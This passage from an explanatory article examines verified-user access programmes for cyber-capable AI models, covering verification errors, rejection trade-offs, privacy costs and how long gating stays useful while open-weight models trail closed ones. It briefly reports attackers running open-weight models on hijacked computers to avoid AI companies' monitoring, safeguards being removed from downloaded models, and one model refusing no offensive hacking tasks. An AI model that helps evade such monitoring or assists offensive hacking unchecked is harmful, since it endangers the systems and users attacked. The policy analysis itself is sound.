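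OpenAI's correction to its verification process in August shows how this can affect one user. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user said they had Daybreak Blue for more than a month, then lost it because of the company's error. OpenAI invited the user to verify again and then judged them ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the old result or change the new one. Outsiders can't tell which decision was right, since the original approval may have been the mistake. The user couldn't find out either, because OpenAI doesn't let support staff explain why an applicant failed.

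Catching slightly more fraudsters can mean rejecting many more honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 defenders and 500 fraudsters apply, and the check rejects 5% of the defenders and 90% of the fraudsters. It would turn away 500 defenders and let in 50 fraudsters, who would make up about 0.5% of the approved accounts. A stricter check that rejected 20% of the defenders and 98% of the fraudsters would keep out 40 more fraudsters but also turn away 1,500 more defenders. These numbers are invented, and neither company has published its real ones.

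Members also give up some privacy to be verified. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to check identities, according to Biometric Update. A researcher who works under a pseudonym has to reveal their name to at least one company. Stored requests can be even more sensitive. They help the AI company find misuse, but anyone who stole them could learn about unfixed flaws.

Strong account security can also lock out the owner. OpenAI's stricter setting for individuals disables passwords and the usual recovery by email. OpenAI warns members that they may be unable to recover their account if they lose all their login methods and recovery keys.

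Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Any programme that can reject applicants picks winners and losers to some extent. Anthropic reduces this effect by giving applicants for a higher tier access to any lower tier they qualify for while they wait. Rejected applicants can also keep using the general models, so they lose only some capability.

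### How long does the gate matter?

Attackers can avoid vetting by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, and users can often remove their safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that it was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

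Other evaluators have reached broadly similar results. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that an earlier model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the frontier. The four-month estimate came from 70 tasks testing individual skills, and the seven-month estimate came from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI considered the network tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and they didn't include active defenders. The gap for models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

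The gap also depends on the task. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop working attacks.

Open-weight models are already good enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

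Techzine reports that a group linked to China runs open-weight models on computers it has broken into, which lets it avoid monitoring by AI companies. No verified-user programme can affect that use. Open-weight models also limit what the account-days calculation can show, because an attacker whose account is closed may continue with a less capable model.

Restricting Mythos can still help if defenders use the delay before open-weight models catch up to find and fix flaws, because attackers can't exploit a fixed flaw, whichever model they use later. In that case, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went too far when it concluded in June that progress in open-weight models had overtaken the argument about restricting Mythos. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for the same reason. It also warns that its results don't predict when open-weight models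 will match the unusually large advance made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the delay could be longer for those two models.

If the gate is useful for only six or seven months, slow decisions use up much of its value. Misuse that goes unnoticed for 66 days lasts about a third of that period. A defender who waits two weeks for Red Team Access loses about 7% of that period, along with the benefit of any fixes they would have made while waiting.

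Verified-user programmes may be useful for much longer than any one restriction, because each new closed model starts another period in which access matters. Restrictions on older models should loosen as open-weight models catch up, or honest users will keep going through vetting for little benefit. Z.ai planned from the start to loosen access to GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners controlled access before releasing it for download. OpenAI already gives Daybreak Blue members fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol than on the newer GPT-6.2 models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule for when to lift the restrictions on an older model.
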